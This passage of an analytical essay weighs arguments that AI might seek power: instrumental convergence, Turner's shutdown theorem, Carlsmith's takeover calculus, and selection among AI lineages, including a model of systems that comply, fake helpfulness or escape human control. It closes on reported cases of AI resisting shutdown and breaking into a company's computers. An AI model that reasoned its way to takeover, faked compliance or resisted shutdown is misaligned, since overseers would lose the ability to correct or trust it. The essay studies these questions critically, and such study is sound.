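A critic could trace the image of AI as a willing servant to the claims of slaveholders as easily as Cave traces the fear of AI to colonialism. Slaveholders in the American South often insisted that the people they enslaved were contented, and in 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright described running away as a mental illness. But this history would be a poor reply to Heylighen, whose argument depends on how training works, not on why people might like to believe its conclusion.

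### What the objection defeats

Conquerors' ambition is weak evidence about AI, because that ambition came at least partly from an evolutionary history that AI doesn't share. Someone who believed premise 3 mainly because humans have so often wanted to dominate should believe it less. If they had given each of the four premises an 80% chance and lowered this one to 40%, the chance of all four being true would fall from about 41% to about 20%.

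The objection is a reason to think AI is less likely to want to dominate. How much less likely depends on the chance that the motive comes from another source, such as human text, a developer's decision, competition among AI systems or the pursuit of some other goal. The objection barely addresses these sources, except where Heylighen adds his account of training. It also doesn't apply to displacement, which requires no wish to dominate.

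## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

One reply to the evolutionary objection is that an AI wouldn't need an evolved drive to compete, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to keep running until it has fetched it. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." On this view, an AI could seek power and resist shutdown without enjoying power or fearing death.

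The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He warned that even a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five instrumental goals that would help achieve a wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. For example, an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, so it would have a reason to want the world's chips and electricity. It would also have a reason to seek power over people, because they might switch it off and they use energy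 and materials that it could put into computers.

Bostrom's thesis is that having power would be useful to an AI, and that the AI will therefore try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him achieve his own goals, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

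Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument for the first claim requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, stealing a van might improve a robot's chance of getting coffee compared with doing nothing, but not compared with walking to the kitchen.

### A theorem about staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically to find out whether the worry comes only from treating machines like people, as LeCun and Zador suspect.

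A small example shows how their result works. Suppose an agent can end up permanently off, or stay on and permanently run a library, a farm or a bakery. Its goal assigns each of these four outcomes a reward, a number for how good the outcome is, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest reward. Nobody knows its goal, so suppose the four rewards come independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best, so being off is best in a quarter of cases and staying on is best in the other three quarters.

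The proof doesn't depend on a particular distribution. With any four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Being off gets the 9 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. In general, if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and can reach at least two lasting outcomes besides being off, most ways of assigning the rewards give it a reason to avoid shutdown. That majority grows with the number of outcomes the agent can reach by staying on, and would be 99% if there were 99 of them.

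Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If someone kept the rules of movement but replaced the score with an arbitrary one, staying alive would usually still be better, because a living player can reach thousands of other situations while a dead one is stuck with one final screen.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck with a single outcome can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two outcomes can expect 2/3, because it takes the better one. Being shut down leaves an agent with a single outcome, so staying on to keep more outcomes available counts as seeking power in this sense.

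### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues accept that trained systems rarely do this in complicated environments, even when they outperform people, but they expect their main conclusions to still apply to such systems. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to several kinds of agent that choose less well. Turner has since criticised people for using the original theorem to predict how trained systems will behave.

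The agent also loses nothing by waiting, because it cares only about the long run. Suppose instead that the library, the farm and the bakery take time to set up, and that the delay halves their value to the agent. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, staying on is best for only 37.5% of goals, and immediate shutdown is best for the rest. Turner and colleagues have a separate result for impatient agents, but it requires a degree of symmetry between the agent's options that they admit is hard to find.

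The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a problem with counting outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave. If there are twelve, they make up twelve of the agent's fifteen lasting outcomes, so 80% of reward assignments favour going to Dreamland. It seems more likely that a sensible agent would regard all twelve kinds of sheep-counting as much the same than that adding them would solve the problem of AI safety so easily. If so, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, including in the original example.

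Dreamland is a good objection to the fractions but a weaker one to the coffee argument, which doesn't involve counting outcomes. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, because none of them contains coffee.

### Trained systems do not have random goals

Developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner and colleagues themselves say that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad illustrates the difference this makes with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but his upbringing made it very unlikely that he would learn those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways of assigning values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely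 to commit one. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, similarly argues that most arrangements of car parts don't work, but that this is no reason to expect a particular car to break down.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to answer this objection in 2023 by considering only goals that fit a system's training. Training covers a limited range of situations, and many goals could produce the same good behaviour in all of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that a system with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof still treats the goals as varying more or less at random outside training, which Thorstad would dispute.

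AI systems sometimes pursue unintended goals outside training. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model would make a mistake like this, because it has learned from text about nearly every area of human life. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's example. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

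The refusal is good evidence that such a system would understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what the system would do if it ran a laboratory, because answering a question about tumours is easy and doesn't require the system to give anything up. Still, the objection considerably weakens the theorem as a forecast. Predicting what a trained system will want requires studying its training, and knowing what proportion of all possible goals favour survival is not enough.

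### Gallow's weaker result

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. The values are independent of each other, and no outcome is more likely than another to get a high one. If Sia has just two options that lead to different results, such as seizing a data centre and leaving it alone, her random desires are equally likely to favour either.

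This differs from Bostrom's picture partly because Sia can care about what she does as well as the outcome. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she may dislike stopping to conquer the world, even if she could calculate faster afterwards.

With more options, and with decisions that come in stages, Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose:

- actions that leave less to chance
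- actions that preserve her present desires
- actions that give her more choices later

The second bias supports one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will take the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If she values the three outcomes independently, she has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep her desires.

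Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because once it has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at. That seems right for an agent that loses interest in something. It is less convincing for an agent that wants pi calculated and learns that people will retrain it, because before the retraining it still cares whether anyone will be calculating pi afterward.

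The third bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a survival instinct. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If there are up to ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely, she will probably risk her life to have more choices. The first bias may have the opposite effect. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that Sia has one bias towards power-seeking plans, because there are more of them, and one against, because they are less predictable. He doesn't know which is stronger.

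An outcome can also be unlikely even when there is a bias toward it. Gallow says that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the biases are some reason for worry but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

Sia's random desires, however, are much stranger than the goals in Bostrom's examples. She might love one world and hate another that differs from it by a single grain of sand. With goals such as making paperclips or curing diseases, more of the same thing is usually better, and resources help with most goals of that kind. Gallow's result is a good reply to the claim that instrumental convergence follows from random goals alone, but we can infer less from it about AI systems with the sort of goals a company might try to give them.

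### A reason to stay on is not a reason to conquer

Thorstad thinks that people who worry about power-seeking need a much stronger claim than they usually defend. They have to show that many AI systems would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. It isn't enough to show that power would help with many goals, or that many systems would seek some of it. Thorstad wants his salary every month and would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

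An AI would therefore need more than a slightly wrong goal to have a reason to take over the world. If it valued people drinking green tea a little too much, it would be misaligned, in the sense of having a goal people didn't intend, but that would hardly lead it to take over. Thorstad suggests that misalignment might be bad enough if the AI cared far too little about people losing control, or if it valued something else so highly that it outweighed that loss.

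The theorem about shutdown doesn't fill this gap. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others. Power in their sense is also useful for harmless goals. An AI that wanted to save the whales could do so more easily with more options, and it could have those options without taking away anyone else's.

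An AI can be dangerous without wanting world domination. If it resists one attempt to switch it off, people will probably try harder, and it may then need more resources to resist the next attempt. People may eventually give up, the AI may give in, or the two may fight, depending on how strong each side is and whether they can reach a settlement.

### Whether programs have goals

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, thinks the whole argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from the "goals" of programs. The former are drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, while the latter are narrow targets that depend on the context. In an essay for Human Progress, he gives the example of a chess program, which picks the moves most likely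 to win but doesn't resist when someone unplugs it one move before checkmate.

That is a neat answer to Omohundro's chess robot, but there are two possible reasons the program doesn't resist being unplugged. One is that its goal covers only the current game. The other is that it has no information about anything except the board, so it can't take into account how being unplugged would affect its chances of winning. Omohundro had in mind a robot that understood the world around it. A language model can already explain what a power switch is, so the second reason is less and less reassuring.

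Boudry's position is therefore stronger as a proposal for how to build AI. He would make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that it applies only while the system is running and is always subject to further instructions. He would also set the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This is hard to do. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues studied simple ways of making an agent accept an off switch and found that these could leave it with a reason to stop people pressing the switch, or to get them to press it. Developers also can't write such a rule directly into a language model's goals. They have to train the model to follow it and then test whether it does.

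Boudry also argues with the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. The group defends talk of AI systems' drives because it helps predict what the systems do, and because developers at the leading companies talk that way themselves. Boudry replies that this assumes each system has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent, whereas many current systems are loose collections of models that run briefly and then stop. One of his readers answered that this is changing, as agents pursue goals over longer and longer periods.

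Instrumental convergence requires a system that chooses steps because they lead to a result, and that does so for long enough that staying on or gaining resources would make a difference. The system doesn't need a self or an urge to survive. A delivery agent that plans a new route when a road is closed already treats the closure as an obstacle, and it might treat an operator who tried to stop it the same way. Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee this, but his distinction doesn't rule it out, because even a narrow, temporary goal can be easier to achieve if nobody interferes.

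### Whether an AI could calculate its way to power

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence for a different reason. He thinks an AI devoted to a single goal would have too much to work out. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would need to list everything that might get in the way, including hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, meteorites and every person alive. It would then need a strategy for each obstacle, and would have to check how the strategies affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would create a problem with rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would create new problems. The number of combinations grows so fast that a computer made from every particle in the universe couldn't examine them all.

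This is a version of the frame problem, a puzzle in AI about how a system can tell which of countless facts matter to a decision. Heylighen thinks people solve it with many learned and inherited values, which rule out most options before anyone considers them. Language models have picked up something similar from human text. He thinks an AI that ignored all values except one could no longer focus on what matters, so it couldn't become the brilliant, single-minded optimiser that Bostrom describes.

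His argument shows that no AI could pursue power perfectly, but an AI wouldn't have to. Chess programs beat the best human players by concentrating on promising moves, even though there are more possible games than particles in the observable universe. Similarly, Cortés got from the coast to Tenochtitlan without listing every obstacle on the way.

Heylighen argues more convincingly that an AI would learn human values along with its shortcuts. Having many values also helps, because each can keep the others from going to extremes, as a wish to lose weight restrains someone who likes cake. But gaining money, allies and influence is one of the most familiar shortcuts in human writing, so a model asked to run a company would presumably think of raising funds early on. The values it learned might stop it from stealing money, but they give it no reason not to raise any.

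### When takeover becomes attractive

Carlsmith sets out what else must be true for an AI to have good reason to attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and carry them through, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about the results of its actions over a long enough period. An AI that has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month.

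Carlsmith expects companies to build in most of this, because customers want agents that can organise a birthday party or run a business. He thinks the time horizon is a weak point in the usual arguments. Training an AI to make money over the next year wouldn't make it care about the next billion years.

An AI that meets these conditions still has to prefer takeover to its other options. In Carlsmith's framework, this depends on five things:

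- **Ambition:** how much better the world after a successful takeover would be, by the AI's own standards.
- **Alternatives:** how well it could do without trying to take over, for example by doing its job or accepting a settlement.
- **Odds:** how likely an attempt is to succeed.
- **Failure:** how bad a failed attempt would be for it.
- **Inhibitions:** how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

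Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its best peaceful alternative at 80. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 80%. If the peaceful alternative were worth only 20, a chance above 20% would be enough. Suppose instead that the alternative is still worth 80, but the AI dislikes the deception a takeover involves, which lowers the value of an attempt by 15 whether or not it succeeds. It would then need a chance above 95%. If the dislike lowered the value by more than 20, the AI would not attempt a takeover even if success were certain.

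These numbers help explain Thorstad's observation that very few people try to take over the world, although nearly everyone would find more power useful. Most people have poor odds and tolerable alternatives, and many would hate what they had to do to seize power. An AI might be in the same position at first, but its odds could improve much more than a person's ever do.

The classic arguments for AI risk mostly leave out this calculation because they start from the premise that takeover would be easy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed and would lose almost nothing by trying, even a tiny benefit is reason enough. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Inhibitions are also less likely to stop an AI that has many ways to take over. One that refuses to lie, for example, might find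 a way to mislead people that it doesn't regard as lying.

Carlsmith thinks the outcome is much less clear for weaker systems. If an AI could take over only by hacking data centres or deceiving its operators, fairly crude training against both might be enough to stop it. Weaker systems matter because they will come first, and people could use them to help make later ones safe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It argues that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but may not predict much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. A fleet of lorries gives more power than a laboratory to an agent that wants to move furniture, but not to one that wants to cure a disease. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power,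 because an agent that controlled everything would have both the lorries and the laboratory.

### What this reply does to the analogy

If the reply works, it explains the motive in premise 3 without relying on past conquests. An AI would seek power because of its own goals and circumstances, whatever drove Cortés. The fact that AI didn't evolve would matter much less, and past conquests would only illustrate the motive.

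If the reply fails, the evolutionary objection holds, and past conquests can't show that an AI would have a motive to seek power. They can still be evidence about how likely an attempt would be to succeed, which is important in Carlsmith's framework. Kokotajlo used them mainly for that purpose.

History offers a little support for instrumental convergence. Missionaries, gold-hunters and trading companies wanted different things, but many of them found soldiers, ships and land useful. This is weak evidence about AI, because the people involved all shared the same inherited human drives. Even for them, the drawbacks of power sometimes outweighed its benefits, as the directors of the East India Company repeatedly told their officials.

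## Whether selection among AI systems could produce selfish ones

Another reply to the evolutionary objection is that natural selection may act on AI too. Companies build many different systems, they copy some far more than others, and the copies keep the traits of the originals. If systems that look after themselves are copied more, selfishness could spread without anyone wanting it to. That would supply the motive in premise 3 of the argument from conquest.

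The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries may make selection a dominant force in AI development, whatever the designers intend. He infers that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, and a less responsible rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and other companies must copy the rival or lose business. After months without trouble, companies stop checking their agents' decisions and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that talk their supervisors out of switching them off stay in use longer. Eventually AI systems design their own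 successors. If Hendrycks is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems, because less scrupulous systems will outcompete the safe ones.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, although no lion is trying to spread its genes. On this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable ones. Because this definition is much broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, evidence that AI is becoming selfish in Hendrycks's sense could be evidence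 that it is displacing people, without showing that any AI wants to survive or rule.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs wherever:

- the members of a population differ (variation)
- later members resemble the earlier ones they come from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention)
- some variants leave more successors than others (differential fitness)

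Selection doesn't require genes or even living things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome gained features that users liked, people abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft based its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Companies train models of many sizes for many purposes, and customers adapt them further. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every new model adds to the variation that natural selection needs. But millions of running copies of the same model add hardly any, because they differ mainly in what users have told them, and those differences usually disappear when the conversation ends. Agents that keep notes and pass them on to other agents are an exception.

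**Heredity.** A copied file is identical to the original. A new model inherits less directly, through the design, data and training methods its developers reuse, or through training on the older model's answers. Hendrycks says this is enough, since Lewontin's condition requires only resemblance. It is less certain that a particular trait will carry over. A tendency to hide mistakes, for example, is likely to pass to a model's successor only if the developers reused whatever caused it. But AI systems can also inherit what earlier versions learned, which animals can't do through their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary gives this as one reason why AI might evolve much faster than living things.

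**Differential fitness.** People currently decide which models to copy, with researchers choosing which versions to keep, managers which to release, and customers which to pay for. Being useful helps a model spread, but Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful does too. Being likeable can also help. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in its chatbot in August 2025, some users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. People still made the final decision, though, and OpenAI withdrew the model from the chatbot again in February 2026.

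Current AI therefore meets all three conditions, at least loosely. Cars and telephones also meet them, and they have evolved for a century without developing any wish to survive.

### Breeding and the wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think this tells us much about what AI will be like. They use a framework by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from typical natural selection on most of the dimensions they discuss.

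| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development now |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, with some systems redesigned from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What determines which variants spread | Success in surviving and reproducing | People's choices |

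The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas engineers can predict some of the effects of a change and reject a system they don't like. Both kinds of selection meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to argue that natural selection will act on AI, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only when nobody is choosing which systems to keep.

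Selection has made many dog breeds gentle and obedient. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and aggressive dogs often have fewer puppies because people kill them or keep them from mating. Domestication can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups whined for human attention and licked people as dogs do, and by the twentieth 35% did.

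Belyaev's institute also bred a line of foxes for aggression towards people. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred dogs to fight, and say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich argue that what AI becomes depends on what its breeders want and whether they can get it.

### Twenty rounds of copying

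Suppose 10% of a company's AI systems are self-directed, meaning they put their own spread ahead of the work people give them. In each round the company copies its systems, making w copies of each self-directed system for every copy it makes of each other system. The ratio of self-directed systems to others starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by w each round, so after 20 rounds it is w²⁰/9.

If the company often detects self-directed systems, so that w is 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.0135 and their share to about 1.3%. If they go undetected and their behaviour gives them a small advantage, so that w is 1.1, the ratio rises to 0.75 and their share to about 43%. After another 20 rounds, their share would be about 83%.

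The company doesn't need perfect tests to keep w from rising above 1. If self-directed systems would otherwise have a w of 1.1, deleting one in eleven of them before each round of copying keeps their share steady, and deleting 18% brings w down to 0.9. If their advantage were larger, the tests would have to catch more of them.

However, some self-directed systems may be better at hiding than others. Suppose nine-tenths of them are easy to detect and have a w of 0.9, while the remaining tenth hide successfully and have a w of 1.1. The share of self-directed systems falls from 10% to 6% after ten rounds, and the company might conclude that its tests are working. But the share rises to 8% after 20 rounds and a third after 40, when nearly all the remaining self-directed systems are ones that hide.

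Boudry and Friederich reply to this kind of worry that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. They are right, and my example assumes that 10% of the systems are self-directed at the start. But selfishness could come from human text or badly chosen rewards in training, and selection could then make it more common. Boudry and Friederich add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. In the calculation, selfishness builds up because the company never improves its tests.

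### Judging AI by its behaviour

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident in the breeders. Their paper on "evolvable AI", summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without human control. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in May 2026 that this distinction is much like his own between domestication and blind selection, and that blind selection, the dangerous kind, is further off than the three suggest.

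In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding what is inside, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), which would mean many failures if people used it millions of times a day. This estimate assumes that the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

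Boudry replies that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour and knew nothing about genes. But they had time, and one bad dog could do only limited damage. The results were not perfect either. In a 2013 experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, dogs stole more forbidden food in the dark. The New England Skeptical Society (2026) also points out that nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

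Boudry also doubts that language models really deceive anyone. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense, and a gene for successful deception becomes more common. He says that a deployed model has no such stake, because deceiving people doesn't affect its future copies. This is probably true of most individual conversations, but not of the tests a company uses to decide which model to release, since a model that fools them may have millions of copies a week later.

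### A model of humans and AI evolving together

Butler thought that machines would treat people well because they depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when natural selection would make this true. It groups AI systems into lineages, such as all the copies of one family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year.

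In each generation, a system either spends everything it earns on making more copies of itself or spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. Each lineage has an inherited probability f of choosing the aligned action. In normal times, helping people only slows a lineage's growth. But in a fraction p of generations, a disaster such as a fault in shared software hits every system in the lineage at once. The systems then need someone to restore them, and people may prefer those that helped.

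In the simplest case, people restore only helpful systems, they never mistake one kind for the other, and AI systems can't restore themselves. A lineage's average growth rate is then

p log(f h) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f c))

where h is the number of copies that each helpful system leaves after a disaster, and m is the number that each self-directed system leaves in a normal generation. A lineage that never helps (f = 0) dies out in the first disaster. One that always helps survives but may grow too slowly in between. Growth is fastest when f = p/c, or 1 if p/c is greater than 1. If disasters strike in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of earnings, natural selection favours lineages that help 20% of the time. They are in effect buying insurance.

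With the same numbers, this insurance is worthwhile only if people tell the two kinds apart correctly more than about 86% of the time. Otherwise, natural selection favours no help at all. The insurance also stops being worthwhile if AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, even if people never make a mistake. Checking which systems are helpful also takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, each person is better off leaving the work to others, and the checking dies out.

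Even when natural selection favours AI systems that give humans some help, it may not favour enough help for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population. AI systems' dependence on humans still gives humans some protection. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, they become more vulnerable to disasters as the human population shrinks, so in the model they can't drive the number of humans to zero.

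Lo and Zhao also consider a period when people control copying directly, without disasters or rewards. If people judge a system to be self-directed, they reduce its copies by some percentage, called the penalty. A system can comply by actually helping, fake helpfulness while remaining self-directed, or escape by copying itself outside the channels that people control. In their example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and people misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table gives the growth of each kind of system relative to a self-directed system with no penalty.

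| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, ignoring people and accepting the penalty wins. Above it, faking wins, because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never catch the fakers. If people could always tell compliant systems from self-directed ones, compliance would win at any penalty above 10%, but if they were wrong 30% of the time, it wouldn't win at any penalty. Compliance also never wins if faking puts a system at less of a disadvantage than complying does, so making dishonesty difficult may matter more than punishing it harshly.

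If people give up control and stop favoring helpful systems, compliance declines. If fully aligned systems have a 5% selective disadvantage per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰).

Lo and Zhao describe these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of p, c or the error rate. Their model also assumes that a system can spend its earnings on copying itself. At present the earnings go to the company, and a system usually gets more copies by helping customers, so helpfulness may not put it at any disadvantage. Their model is more relevant to services that benefit the public but nobody pays for, and to a future in which AI systems control their own money.

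### Competition between companies and between armies

People decide which AI systems to buy or copy, but nobody chooses the overall result of those decisions. Darwin described a similar process, which he called unconscious selection, in which farmers who kept their best animals gradually changed the breed without meaning to. Market competition probably resembles this more than it resembles deliberate breeding or natural selection.

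Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and regulators investigate accidents. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, lawsuits over the airline's poor security contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers understand it less well, but they don't see why either difference would favour selfishness.

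Passengers dislike unsafe airlines because they might die in a crash. But a company that buys an AI agent may profit when the agent harms other people, for example by misleading customers or hiding pollution. The company would have little use for an agent that spent the budget on copying itself. So competition would tend to favour agents that are loyal to their owners, and would limit harm to outsiders only as far as law and reputation did.

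Judging AI agents by their individual results could also make them worse colleagues. A hen can lay more eggs by driving her cage-mates away from the food, so a breeder who chooses the best individual layers may also be choosing bullies. In an experiment reported in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did when caged together. Yearly deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the fourth. A company could similarly choose AI agents by how well their whole team performs, including its human members.

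Armies also want loyal systems, since a weapon that disobeys orders could attack its own side. But they have good reason to want weapons that avoid destruction, deceive the enemy and keep working when they lose contact with headquarters. If armies copy the designs that survive battles, they will be deliberately selecting for self-preservation. War also leaves less time for testing, and a government that fears losing may accept risks that no airline would. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent such competition.

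The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, which Boudry and Friederich quote. In a walled park the size of a small country, millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. People would build the park, but selection inside it would work much as it does in the wild.

### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI selfish if it went feral. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates, and AI could go feral by copying itself without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, those best at avoiding deletion would leave the most successors. Over many generations, this could produce AI systems that wanted to survive and dominate, and resisted being switched off. Most computer viruses already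 copy themselves, but they don't evolve much because they have no source of variation.

They also suggest that intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. This would make AI less like a wild animal, but not necessarily less dangerous, because the systems would choose by their own standards, and their planning would protect people only if those standards included concern for people.

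Müller and colleagues think feral AI could arrive soon, because AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accept that this copying isn't evolution yet. To evolve in the wild, the copies would have to keep finding computers and electricity, avoid deletion, and pass on their differences for many generations.

Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry, despite their disagreement, supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Testing the model alone might miss this ability, because it could come from the tools, memory and servers that people connect to the model.

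Boudry is also less pessimistic about what would happen if AI did escape. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, he says, and viruses often become less deadly. But a parasite that can live on several host species can survive the extinction of one, and a fungus that infects many kinds of frog has probably driven dozens of species extinct. Feral AI would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and made the chips. Boudry expects people would have to use domesticated AI to hunt down the feral kind, which would work only if the domesticated AI stayed under human control.

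## What AI systems have done when facing shutdown or obstacles

Nobody has to wait for AI to evolve or go feral to look for signs of selfish motives in it. In tests since 2024, some systems have resisted shutdown, and in the summer of 2026 some broke into a real company's computers. How far this supports premise 3 of the argument from conquest, the motive, depends on why they did it. There are at least five possible explanations:

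- A drive to survive: the system values its own operation for its own sake, as an animal values staying alive.
- Survival as a means: it stays on because it can't otherwise finish its task.
- Imitation: it behaves like the machines in stories that fight for their lives.
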